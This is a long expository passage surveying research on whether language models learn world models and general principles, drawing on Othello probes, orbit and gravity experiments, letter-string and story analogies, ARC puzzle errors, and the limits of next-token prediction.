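In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal next moves. They then trained probes, which are small separate models that extract information from a network's internal activity, and used them to identify what was on each square. When they altered the network's internal record of a square, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This second result matters more because a probe can detect information that a network holds but never uses.

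*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. It reports up to 99% accuracy at linking the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and finds that different models learned similar features.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a different question: does a model use the board when it has to learn something new? They call their method an inductive bias probe. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay". If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second. A model that has understood the game should treat these two sequences alike. The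 probe tests this as follows:

1. Give every state (here, every pad) a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train the pretrained model a little further on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record its guesses for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different labellings and compare the guesses.

A model should always make the same guess for two sequences that end in the same state, and often make different guesses for two that end in different states. Vafa and colleagues score each property separately, with 1 for perfect behaviour and 0 for an uninformative model. The table gives some of their results. Unlike transformers, LSTM and Mamba-2 networks carry a running summary of the sequence.

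| Model | Five pads, same state | Five pads, different state | Othello, same state | Othello, different state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the pretrained models had learned their original task. Their top prediction was legal every time on the row of pads and more than 99% of the time in Othello. But pretraining made the transformer worse at telling Othello boards apart. It tended to lump together different boards that allow the same next moves, scoring 0.46 at telling them apart, compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, it often got squares wrong but still drew a board with the correct legal moves.

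Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why such a model would represent some squares more accurately than others. They split the training signal for each square into a direct part, from predicting the next move, and indirect parts, from later moves or other positions in the game. All squares get the indirect parts, but only squares that affect the next move also get the direct part. The total signal for squares that get only the indirect parts was roughly half as strong (a 95% interval of 4.4 to 10.1, against 12.1 to 19.1). Next-token training therefore teaches a model things it doesn't need for the next prediction, but less reliably.

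Vafa and colleagues also report a result more favourable to the models. They trained each network to predict, after every move, which colour had more discs on the board. The pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without pretraining, and it also did better on two similar tasks. So pretraining had taught the transformer something reusable about the board, even though its probe scores were no better than before. The mismatch may arise because random labelling can assign opposite answers to two boards that differ by a single disc. A learner that treats similar boards similarly will do badly at this, even if it represents the board accurately.

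### Planets without gravity

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of coordinates. They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 intervals, so that every coordinate became a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet stays still.

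A model that had found Newton's law of gravitation, F = G·m₁·m₂ / r² (with r for the distance), should need very little help to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave theirs the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, trained it further, and asked for the rest. The predicted forces were poor. They then trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. Two of them were:

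F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

A simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law all five times.

The model may have failed partly because the strength of the force depends on the planet's mass. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a model given only positions can't work it out. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two known force values from every test orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion, and again got nonsensical results. Unknown masses are a weaker explanation for the failure on our own solar system, where the model had to predict the direction of the force as well as its strength, since the force on a planet points towards the sun whatever the masses are.

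The five formulas don't show that the model had five laws of force. The galaxies were random samples of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the search program could use sines, cosines and exponentials. If the model's predictions follow no simple law, such a program will fit a different odd curve to every sample. The safest reading is that the model had no law of force.

### Can a different kind of training recover Newton's law?

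*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the failure to the tokens. The 7,000 steps start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn from data that step 3,000 is next to step 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear prediction of true position from the internal map explained only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distances is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

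More data improved the map, but with diminishing returns. Enlarging the internal code for each token stopped helping at around eight dimensions. Using fewer, coarser steps helped far more, although these experiments used a simple wave in place of orbits. Liu and colleagues found it best to drop tokens and have the network predict coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added random noise in training so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors.

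Even then, the network did not favour Newton's law. What it learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, probes could read off the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (99.8% of the variation) and the force less well (about 90%). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and probes recovered the force with 99.9% accuracy. The reason is in the physics. Over a short time step Δt,

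next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law has this form. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can represent the law, but not whether it would find an unknown one.

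The network with 100 positions made the better forecasts, so in this experiment training for prediction favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's law of gravity. But an ellipse is still a principle, because it gives positions on orbits that were not in the network's training data. It was also sensible to learn from data that contained only orbits around one sun. Newton's law is more complicated, and its advantage is that it also explains tides and falling objects, which the data did not include.

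In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept next-token prediction and added physics to the training. In one version, the network also had to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across three training runs, the average squared error of its forecasts was 0.14, compared with 1.08 without the extra task, although the runs without it varied enormously. The network didn't use its angular momentum outputs to make forecasts, so the improvement was in the prediction itself.

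Recovering the force was harder. After a little training on force labels, the ordinary network's arrows had an average agreement with the true direction of 0.34, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The best of nine versions, which had learned to predict how its own internal state would change as the planet moved, reached 0.54, equivalent to a constant error of 57 degrees. That result comes from a single pretraining run. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) also trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. It reports gains in planning, reasoning and language modelling, and argues that ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee a compact world model.

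These follow-ups weaken the claim that transformers cannot learn physical laws. They are also evidence against the idea that predicting well is enough to find the most fundamental law available, at least for networks of this size trained on one kind of data.

### From orbits to frontier models

A frontier model is larger than a network trained only on planetary coordinates, and its training data includes thousands of statements of Newton's law, along with explanations and worked examples. It can also write a program to apply the law.

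Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and the force at ten of those positions, then asked for the missing values. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

The prompt contained enough information to solve this problem. In Vafa and colleagues' printed example, one labelled point at (−26.06, −7.01) has a value of 0.00002908. Its squared distance from the sun is about 728, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. A second labelled point gives the same product, as expected under the inverse-square law. The missing value at (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is about 657, must then be 0.0212 / 657, or roughly 0.0000323. The training data for all three models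 surely covered inverse-square laws, so the models failed to apply a principle that they could state. However, five solar systems are a small sample, and the developers have since replaced all three models. We can't infer from this result how GPT-6 Astra would do, particularly if it could run code.

### Plus or quus

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, October 2026) brings an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke into this debate. Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. We expect the answer 125. But the person's past answers also fit another operation, which Kripke called "quus". It gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. The past answers therefore can't show which operation the person meant.

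Barman and colleagues apply this to language models. A model's training data and any benchmark are both finite records of use, so a high score can't establish that the model has learned plus rather than some form of quus. The argument is correct, but it applies equally to people. Kripke's answer was that a community keeps correcting its members, and Barman and colleagues reply that a model under test faces only a fixed list of questions. A learner that prefers short descriptions also has a reason to choose plus, because describing quus takes an extra clause. The argument is best taken as advice about testing. A test should keep the rule fixed and check whether the model still follows it as the inputs move further from the training data.

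They did this with ten openly available models. In one test, a model reads a word problem about someone who starts each day with 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (a − b − c)·d, and then apply that formula to a new story with different numbers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were almost equally good at solving the new problems directly.

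| Model | Solving directly | Applying its own formula | The same, with the most extreme numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The larger model found the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It got 181 of those right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the most extreme ones, so most of its errors with extreme numbers came from carrying out the formula. Llama-3.1-70B got 2.3% right with the extreme numbers.

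In another test, Barman and colleagues gave the models a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with five digits to 39% with thirty-five, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. We should expect some decline even from someone who follows the rule but occasionally slips, though Barman and colleagues see such declines as evidence that models haven't mastered it. A person who gets 90% of five-digit sums right makes about one mistake in every 48 steps. At the same rate, they would get 0.9⁷, or 48%, of thirty-five-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B's 39% isn't far below this. For Llama, the same calculation gives 25%, so its fall to zero needs another explanation.

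The models' written working is stronger evidence against their having learned general principles. Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but recorded the steps correctly in only 24 of them. In the other 66, it reached the right answer without following the procedure properly, as Claude did when it described carrying the one. None of the ten models was close to the most capable available, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that tools might extend what models can do.

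### Telling a rule from a large enough collection

On the 113-hour clock, a complete table of 12,769 answers would give the same outputs as the rotation method, so the difference wouldn't matter to a user who only needs clock sums. It matters when the inputs go beyond what a table covers. Error rates can then help distinguish a rule from a collection of heuristics. If someone is following a rule imperfectly, their errors should grow steadily with the number of steps, whereas heuristics may work well up to some boundary and then fail abruptly.

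Researchers can also test for a principle by disabling parts of the network. Deleting a frequency from the clock network affects sums all over the clock, whereas deleting an entry from a table loses only one answer. If a language model has a principle of addition, disabling the part that holds it should harm sums in word problems, computer code and dates together. Another sign is whether the network needs new parts for each extra digit. A network that can add doesn't need them, but one with separate hints for separate ranges of numbers does.

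Learning speed is further evidence of whether a model has learned a principle, and the force experiment was based on it. Someone who knows Newton's law needs only one or two measurements to predict the force all along an orbit. A model that needs thousands probably didn't start with the law in a usable form, though it may still have had the information.

No single test is decisive, since a large collection of heuristics could pass any one of them over some range. Passing all of them on the same skill would be strong evidence of a rule, because a model using heuristics would then have to extend to new cases, fail and learn exactly as a model using a rule would. For the most capable models, outsiders can run only the tests that need no access to the parameters. Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune o3, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro because they are proprietary.

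## Can language models reason by analogy?

Critics who want to show that LLMs can't reason by analogy need to find problems the models can't solve that have a familiar structure but unfamiliar contents. Most experiments give the solver an analogy with one part missing and ask for that part. But a solver who can complete an analogy may still fail to notice one that nobody has pointed out, or may notice it but be unable to use it to solve a new problem.

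### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with GPT-3, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. The version they used, text-davinci-003, had some training after pretraining to make it respond well to requests, but none on these problems. One task was a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test that uses shapes:

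```
[5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7]
[8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2]
[1 2 2] [5 2 7] [  ?  ]
```

The first digits in every row are 5, 8 and 1 in some order, so the missing cell starts with 8. The middle digit stays the same along a row, which gives 2. The last digits are always 3, 2 and 7, which gives 3. The answer is 8 2 3.

GPT-3 beat the average of the 40 students on every type of matrix. Its odds of writing the correct answer were 1.88 times theirs, so if the students had got 50% of the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 65%. The best student made no mistakes. GPT-3 also did better than a group of 57 students on puzzles with strings of letters, where its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, and it tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle as they did. On analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", it matched or beat people on three collections of problems and scored slightly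 lower than them on a fourth.

Webb and colleagues wrote the matrix problems themselves, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers. They suggested that because human language is full of analogies, a model probably has to handle analogies to predict it accurately. They also pointed out that this makes the model's ability dependent on ours, and saw no reason to think the same system would start to reason by analogy without text written by people who already did.

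### One problem, two alphabets

Hofstadter proposed letter-string puzzles as a miniature world for studying analogy. A typical one is:

abc → abd; ijk → ?

Most people would answer ijl. One way to get there is:

1. Compare abc with abd and notice that only the last letter has changed.
2. Describe the change as a relation: the last letter became the one after it in the alphabet.
3. Match abc with ijk, so that k corresponds to c.
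4. Replace k with the letter after it, l.

Someone who described the change as "the last letter became d" would answer ijd. That description fits the example equally well, but it treats d as a particular letter and ignores its relation to c.

The trouble with ijl as evidence of analogy is that anyone who has seen the alphabet often enough could write l after k out of habit. To separate the rule from the habit, we can change the alphabet. Suppose we swap l and r and show the solver the new order:

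a b c d e f g h i j k **r** m n o p q **l** s t u v w x y z

The same four steps now give ijr, because r comes after k.

| Way of solving | Ordinary alphabet | l and r swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule to the alphabet shown | ijl | ijr |
| Continue the familiar sequence | ijl | ijl |
| Copy the letter d | ijd | ijd |

### People and models with altered alphabets

Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 on letter-string analogies. GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply when the puzzles combined a made-up alphabet with larger gaps between letters, while people's stayed high. GPT-3 stayed accurate on only one kind of puzzle, removing a repeated letter, which doesn't require knowing what comes next in the alphabet.

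Lewis and Mitchell (2024) followed with a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and showed the new order with each problem. Harder problems also changed the form of the string, for example by doubling each letter (iijjkkll) or reversing the order. They gave 14 problems each to 263 people recruited online, and tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-003 again) and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

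| Changes to the form of the string | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

These averages include problems in the ordinary alphabet, which made up about a fifth of the models' problems in the top row. On the simplest problems, in that row, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with altered alphabets, especially with symbols.

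The contrast is much weaker on the harder problems, where people also did badly. On problems with one change of form, people's accuracy dropped substantially when the alphabet consisted of symbols. GPT-3's near-tie with people in that row is misleading because its score leaves out the symbol problems.

The scoring might also have been unfair to one side, since it counted answers like ijd as wrong even though they follow from a possible rule. In a sample of errors on the simplest problems, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's errors and 22% of GPT-4's fitted an alternative rule. Accepting those answers raises people's accuracy to roughly 85% and GPT-4's to 57%, which hardly changes the gap between them.

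### Was the difficulty only counting?

Webb and colleagues rejected the conclusion that GPT models can't reason by analogy. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), a reply to early versions of these results, they argued that altered alphabets require the solver to count positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, its accuracy rose significantly, to roughly the human level.

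We can follow its method on an example that Lewis and Mitchell give. It uses a shuffled alphabet in which the 6th to 10th letters are b, f, z, t and n, and the 21st to 25th are p, d, i, c and s:

bfzt → bfzn; pdic → ?

GPT-4 wrote a program to replace each letter with its position in the puzzle's alphabet. The example becomes 6, 7, 8, 9 → 6, 7, 8, 10, and the question becomes 21, 22, 23, 24. Adding one to the last number gives 21, 22, 23, 25, and the 25th letter is s, so the answer is pdis. A solver relying on the ordinary alphabet would answer pdid.

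Lewis and Mitchell replied that a solver only has to find c in the altered alphabet and read the letter after it, without knowing that c is the 24th letter. When they asked GPT-4 directly which letter came next, it was always right without using code, and it was right at least 97% of the time about which letter came before. This is strong evidence that difficulty with counting doesn't fully explain GPT-4's errors, although a model could still lose its place in a problem that takes several steps. Code also helped less when the task was to sort letters or correct one that was out of place, and Webb and colleagues did not test whether it helped with symbols.

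Another experiment by Lewis and Mitchell is even harder to explain by counting. In one version, they moved the empty cell in the digit matrices from the bottom right to a random position. In another, they left the empty cell where it was and replaced the digits with symbols. They had 301 people solve ten problems each.

| Matrix | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
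| Empty cell moved | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 could say where the empty cell was in all nine positions, so it had not misunderstood the layout. In the original format, the missing cell is also the next thing in the text, which suits a model trained to continue text. Moving the cell removes that advantage without changing the puzzle's rules. But the results in the bottom row are good evidence for Webb and colleagues, because the models applied the rules to symbols almost as well as to digits.

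The exchange shows that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could complete many new analogies, but their performance depended on the format in ways that people's did not. It doesn't show that language models in general have this weakness. Lewis and Mitchell left out reasoning models and prompts that ask for step-by-step working because both sides thought a plain prompt was the best test of the original claim. A developer judging what a model can do today would want to know how it performs with step-by-step reasoning.

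### Analogies between whole stories

Letter strings contain only simple relations, such as one letter following another. Stories also involve causes, which matter more in Gentner's theory because they connect other relations. One of the stories she and her colleagues wrote is about a mule named Julius, who suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver then has to choose the better match from two stories about Cindy, who is looking at records in a shop:

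- Cindy suspects that the records are bad and wants to check, but can't afford them and is disappointed.
- Cindy wants the records but can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring.

Both have a disappointed girl and a low opinion of the records, but only the first has the doubt lead to a wish to find out, as it does for Julius.

Webb and colleagues compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of puzzle, and people clearly did better only on story analogies. GPT-3's odds of choosing the correct story were 0.37 times those of 54 students, and when the characters and setting differed from those of the original story, its choices were not clearly better than guesses. GPT-4 did better, but its answers depended on the order of the options. In Lewis and Mitchell's version of the test, GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 cases when the right story came first and in 13 of 18 when it came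 second. The 245 people they recruited were right 78% of the time in either order.

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often resembled the original story sentence by sentence, which could give the answer away. After they rewrote the correct stories to remove this clue, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4 was still slightly ahead, but 18 stories are too few to show whether the rewriting hurt GPT-4 more than it hurt people.

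Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used 360 questions that asked which of two stories was analogous to an original, and made the wrong story share many nouns with the original. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted it as correct only if the model chose the right story both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Llama-2-13b-chat scored 42%, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 55% and Gemma-2-9B-it 61%. These are fairly small, older models, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best current systems would do.

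### Finding a relation and applying it

Lee and colleagues also looked inside such models to see where analogies go wrong. One of their problems was "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only problems for which the model stated both facts correctly when asked directly and didn't produce the answer without the first pair. The three models they tested correctly completed between 43% and 57% of these problems.

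Researchers copied the model's internal representation of a word into a different prompt that led the model to describe what the representation contained. When the model solved the analogy involving "Jane Austen" and "1984", the representations of these terms often contained the relation "author of". When it failed, they contained this relation much less often, although they still held plenty of information about Austen and the book.

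To find out whether models also had trouble applying a relation, Lee and colleagues took problems that a model had failed and made two changes:

1. They replaced the first pair with one from a problem with the same relation that the model had solved. This corrected 32% to 38% of the failures, depending on the model.
2. For the rest, they copied the representation of the pair's second item (the author, in the example) into the position of the word "as". This corrected another 26% to 38% of those that remained.

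If a model fails even with a pair that worked before, the first pair is probably not the problem. The second change suggests that the model sometimes had the relation but did not transfer it to the new item. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mainly struggle to find the relation and can then apply it fairly easily. Their figures for the second change are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best-performing combination of network layers. Together, the two changes corrected between 50% and 62% of the failures, which leaves many unexplained.

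They also found a sign of something like structure-mapping in the story problems. For each word or part of a word in one story, they found the closest match in the other story according to the model's internal representations, then counted the pairs in which each was the other's closest match. Models that answered correctly had more such pairs between the analogous stories than between the stories with similar nouns. In one example, the pairs included water with air and house with lungs. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the models used these matches to choose an answer.

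A simple classifier could also tell the analogous stories from the look-alikes with about 83% accuracy, using activity in the middle layers of the Qwen model. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents analogical structure. But the look-alikes shared nouns with the original story and the analogous stories mostly didn't, so the classifier could have learned to detect shared nouns instead.

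### Unfamiliar rules and newer models

Altered-alphabet problems require a solver to find a rule and apply it to unfamiliar material. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested only the second step by giving models the rules of invented languages without any examples. One prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. When told to write a story in a language made from those pairs, GPT-4o produced text in which a median of 57% of letter pairs came from the list. When the prompt included the same list but asked for ordinary English, the figure was 0.2%. GPT-4o was therefore following the instruction and not just repeating letter pairs from the prompt.

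In a harder task, some of the models exactly translated sentences into a language whose correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. Llama, the only one of the five set-ups without any training after pretraining, was the weakest. On the rare letter pairs, its results with the instruction were not reliably different from those when it had merely seen the list. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction against the usual patterns of text. The result makes it less likely that strange symbols alone explain the failures with altered alphabets, but it doesn't show that the models could have found the rules for themselves.

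In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to make the same change to a new grid. The hard part is finding the rule. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared the mistakes that people and reasoning models make on these puzzles. They started with a program that solves each puzzle, had a language model edit it, and kept any edited version that gave exactly the same wrong answer as a person or model had. They reproduced about half of the human errors they analysed and between 51% and 63% of the models' errors.

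In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. People's most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Relying on the wrong feature was the most common error for both people and models. Both also tended to settle on rules simpler than the correct one. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, oversimplified more when it had less time to reason, and its accuracy fell from 72% at the highest reasoning setting to 25% at the lowest. People averaged about 60% on a first attempt.

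These errors look more like hasty reasoning than a complete inability to find relations. But a program that reproduces an answer doesn't necessarily describe how anyone arrived at it. People and models also found different puzzles difficult. Their success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, while those of different models and settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Reasoning models may therefore look for rules differently from people, even when they make similar kinds of mistakes.

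### Noticing an analogy and using it

In all these tests, the solver is told that there is a pattern to find. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied what happens without that hint. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with radiation when a ray strong enough to kill it would also damage the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people had first read about a general whose army would set off mines if it all took one road to a fortress, so he divides it into small groups that arrive by different roads.

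Webb and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3 and compared its answers with the earlier findings about people.

| What the solver read | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| The tumour problem alone | Rarely found the solution | Suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour |
| The general's story first | More likely to find it | Found it |
| The general's story and two unrelated ones first | Much less likely to find it | Gave its original answer again |
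| The same stories, with a hint to consider them | Often found it | Found it |

People often fail to notice a helpful analogy even when they have just read it, so a definition of AGI based on human performance can't require a machine to notice every one. GPT-3 showed the same pattern, but in too few demonstrations to estimate how often it would succeed. The tumour problem and the general's story are so well known that both were probably in its training data. If so, GPT-3 failed to connect them on its own when it was given only the tumour problem.

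A problem can also remind people of something that happened years ago. GPT-3 had no memory of particular past conversations, and once the general's story was no longer in its prompt, it went back to its original answer. Developers can now store past problems and let a model search them, but the model still has to identify which one is relevant when the surface details differ.

A solver may find the right analogy but be unable to use it. One experiment, originally designed for children, involved moving gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl using objects such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube. Children were more likely to find a solution if they had first heard a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles. GPT-3 correctly matched the main parts of the story to the parts of the problem, but most of its plans were elaborate and would not have worked. Webb and colleagues attribute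 this to its poor understanding of physical objects, though the children also had the advantage of handling the real objects.

GPT-4 with code did better at using a match between unlike things. It treated an unfamiliar alphabet as a list of numbers, solved the problem numerically, and converted the answer back into letters. Programmers do this so often that GPT-4 may have been following a familiar method, but it still had to recognise that the method would work for an alphabet it had never seen.

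## Does training on the next token set a limit that scale cannot remove?

GPT-4's trouble with unfamiliar alphabets might disappear in a better model. Some critics make a stronger claim, that next-token prediction has a defect no amount of scale can repair. The defect can't be that some texts are out of reach for a system that writes one token at a time, because the chain rule of probability breaks any distribution over texts into next-token probabilities:

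P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ | p) = P(r₁ | p) · P(r₂ | p, r₁) · … · P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Here p is the prompt, and r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the response. Suppose an engineer who is asked whether a bridge is safe starts with "No" 40% of the time, and follows "No" with "because" half the time. The engineer then starts with "No because" 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, and so does any model that has learned both probabilities. If a model gets every factor right, it gives each whole response as often as the engineer does, however much planning the response took.

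This argument shows only that a perfect next-token predictor exists, though *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calls it the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. Real models make errors, which might build up over a long text. Training might not lead a model to the right predictor. A transformer also makes only one pass through its layers for each token, and it might be unable to calculate some of the probabilities in that pass.

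### Do small errors build up?

LeCun argues that they do, and exponentially. In the form that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives, if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

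At a 1% error rate per token, only about one 1,000-token answer in 23,000 is correct. Making errors ten times rarer allows answers about ten times as long with the same chance of being correct, but that chance still approaches zero as answers get longer. If the formula described real models, scaling would reduce the problem without removing it.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, whatever came before, and that one wrong token ruins the answer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) defends the second assumption by arguing that a model cannot roll back an early error itself. A model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo that step.

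Checking intermediate steps can greatly improve accuracy. If the 1,000-token answer with a 1% error rate per token is divided into 50 steps of 20 tokens, each step has an 82% chance of being right. A model could check every step and try again when it finds a mistake. If it never rejects a correct step, catching 90% of the faulty ones raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.004% to 33%, and catching 99% raises it to 89%.

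These invented figures depend on the assumption that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is wrong if a false belief leads the model to the same mistake every time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* distinguishes gaps in knowledge, which recur across attempts, from mistakes that vary between them. This distinction helps explain why combining several attempts improves reasoning but not the recall of facts.

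Errors can also make further errors more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two LLMs predicted the last digit of an answer better when given the correct earlier digits than after writing their own. The last digit of a sum or product doesn't depend on the earlier ones, so the models may have been continuing a text that already looked wrong in the same manner. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how this could get worse over time:

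error rate at step t ≈ q·(1 + c)^(t−1)

Here q is the error rate without earlier mistakes, and c is how much earlier mistakes raise it. If both are 0.01, the error rate reaches 2.7% by the hundredth step. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic. Two numbers, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, predicted accuracy well on a variety of these tasks. Small errors do accumulate in such tasks, but Raju and Netrapalli interpret the failures as noise rather than a collapse of reasoning, and they could reduce the error rate by changing the prompt. Whether a model fails on long answers therefore depends partly on how well it notices and repairs mistakes, which training can improve.

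### A shortcut that hides the plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the compounding argument misses a deeper problem, because it takes for granted that training produces an accurate next-token predictor. They designed a simple puzzle on which it doesn't. Several paths, or arms, lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. It sees the links in random order:

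```
4→20   7→3   12→5   7→9   3→12   9→4      start: 7   goal: 20
```

The easy way is to work backwards. Only 4 leads to 20, only 9 leads to 4, and 7 leads to 9, so the answer is 7, 9, 4, 20. Ordinary training makes this method hard to discover, because the training program supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer whenever the model predicts the next one.

| Token to predict | Answer so far | What the model has to do |
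|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | Trace the path back from the goal |
| 4 | 7, 9 | Find the link that starts with 9 |
| 20 | 7, 9, 4 | Find the link that starts with 4 |

Only the first choice requires a plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut for the rest the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later tokens and has to learn the first choice from the first token alone. That choice requires several look-ups in sequence, and the model gets no credit if even one is wrong. If each of five look-ups could work in ten ways, only one of 100,000 combinations would help.

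They trained transformers and Mamba networks on up to 200,000 of these puzzles. The models fitted the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in five for a graph with five arms. When the researchers started a model on a randomly chosen arm, it almost always followed that arm to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

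Reversing the answer, so that the model writes 20, 4, 9, 7, made the task easy even for networks trained from scratch. Another change replaced the correct prefix with dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path at once. Most graphs were too difficult for the models to learn this way, but they succeeded on some of the easier ones, learning the end of the path first.

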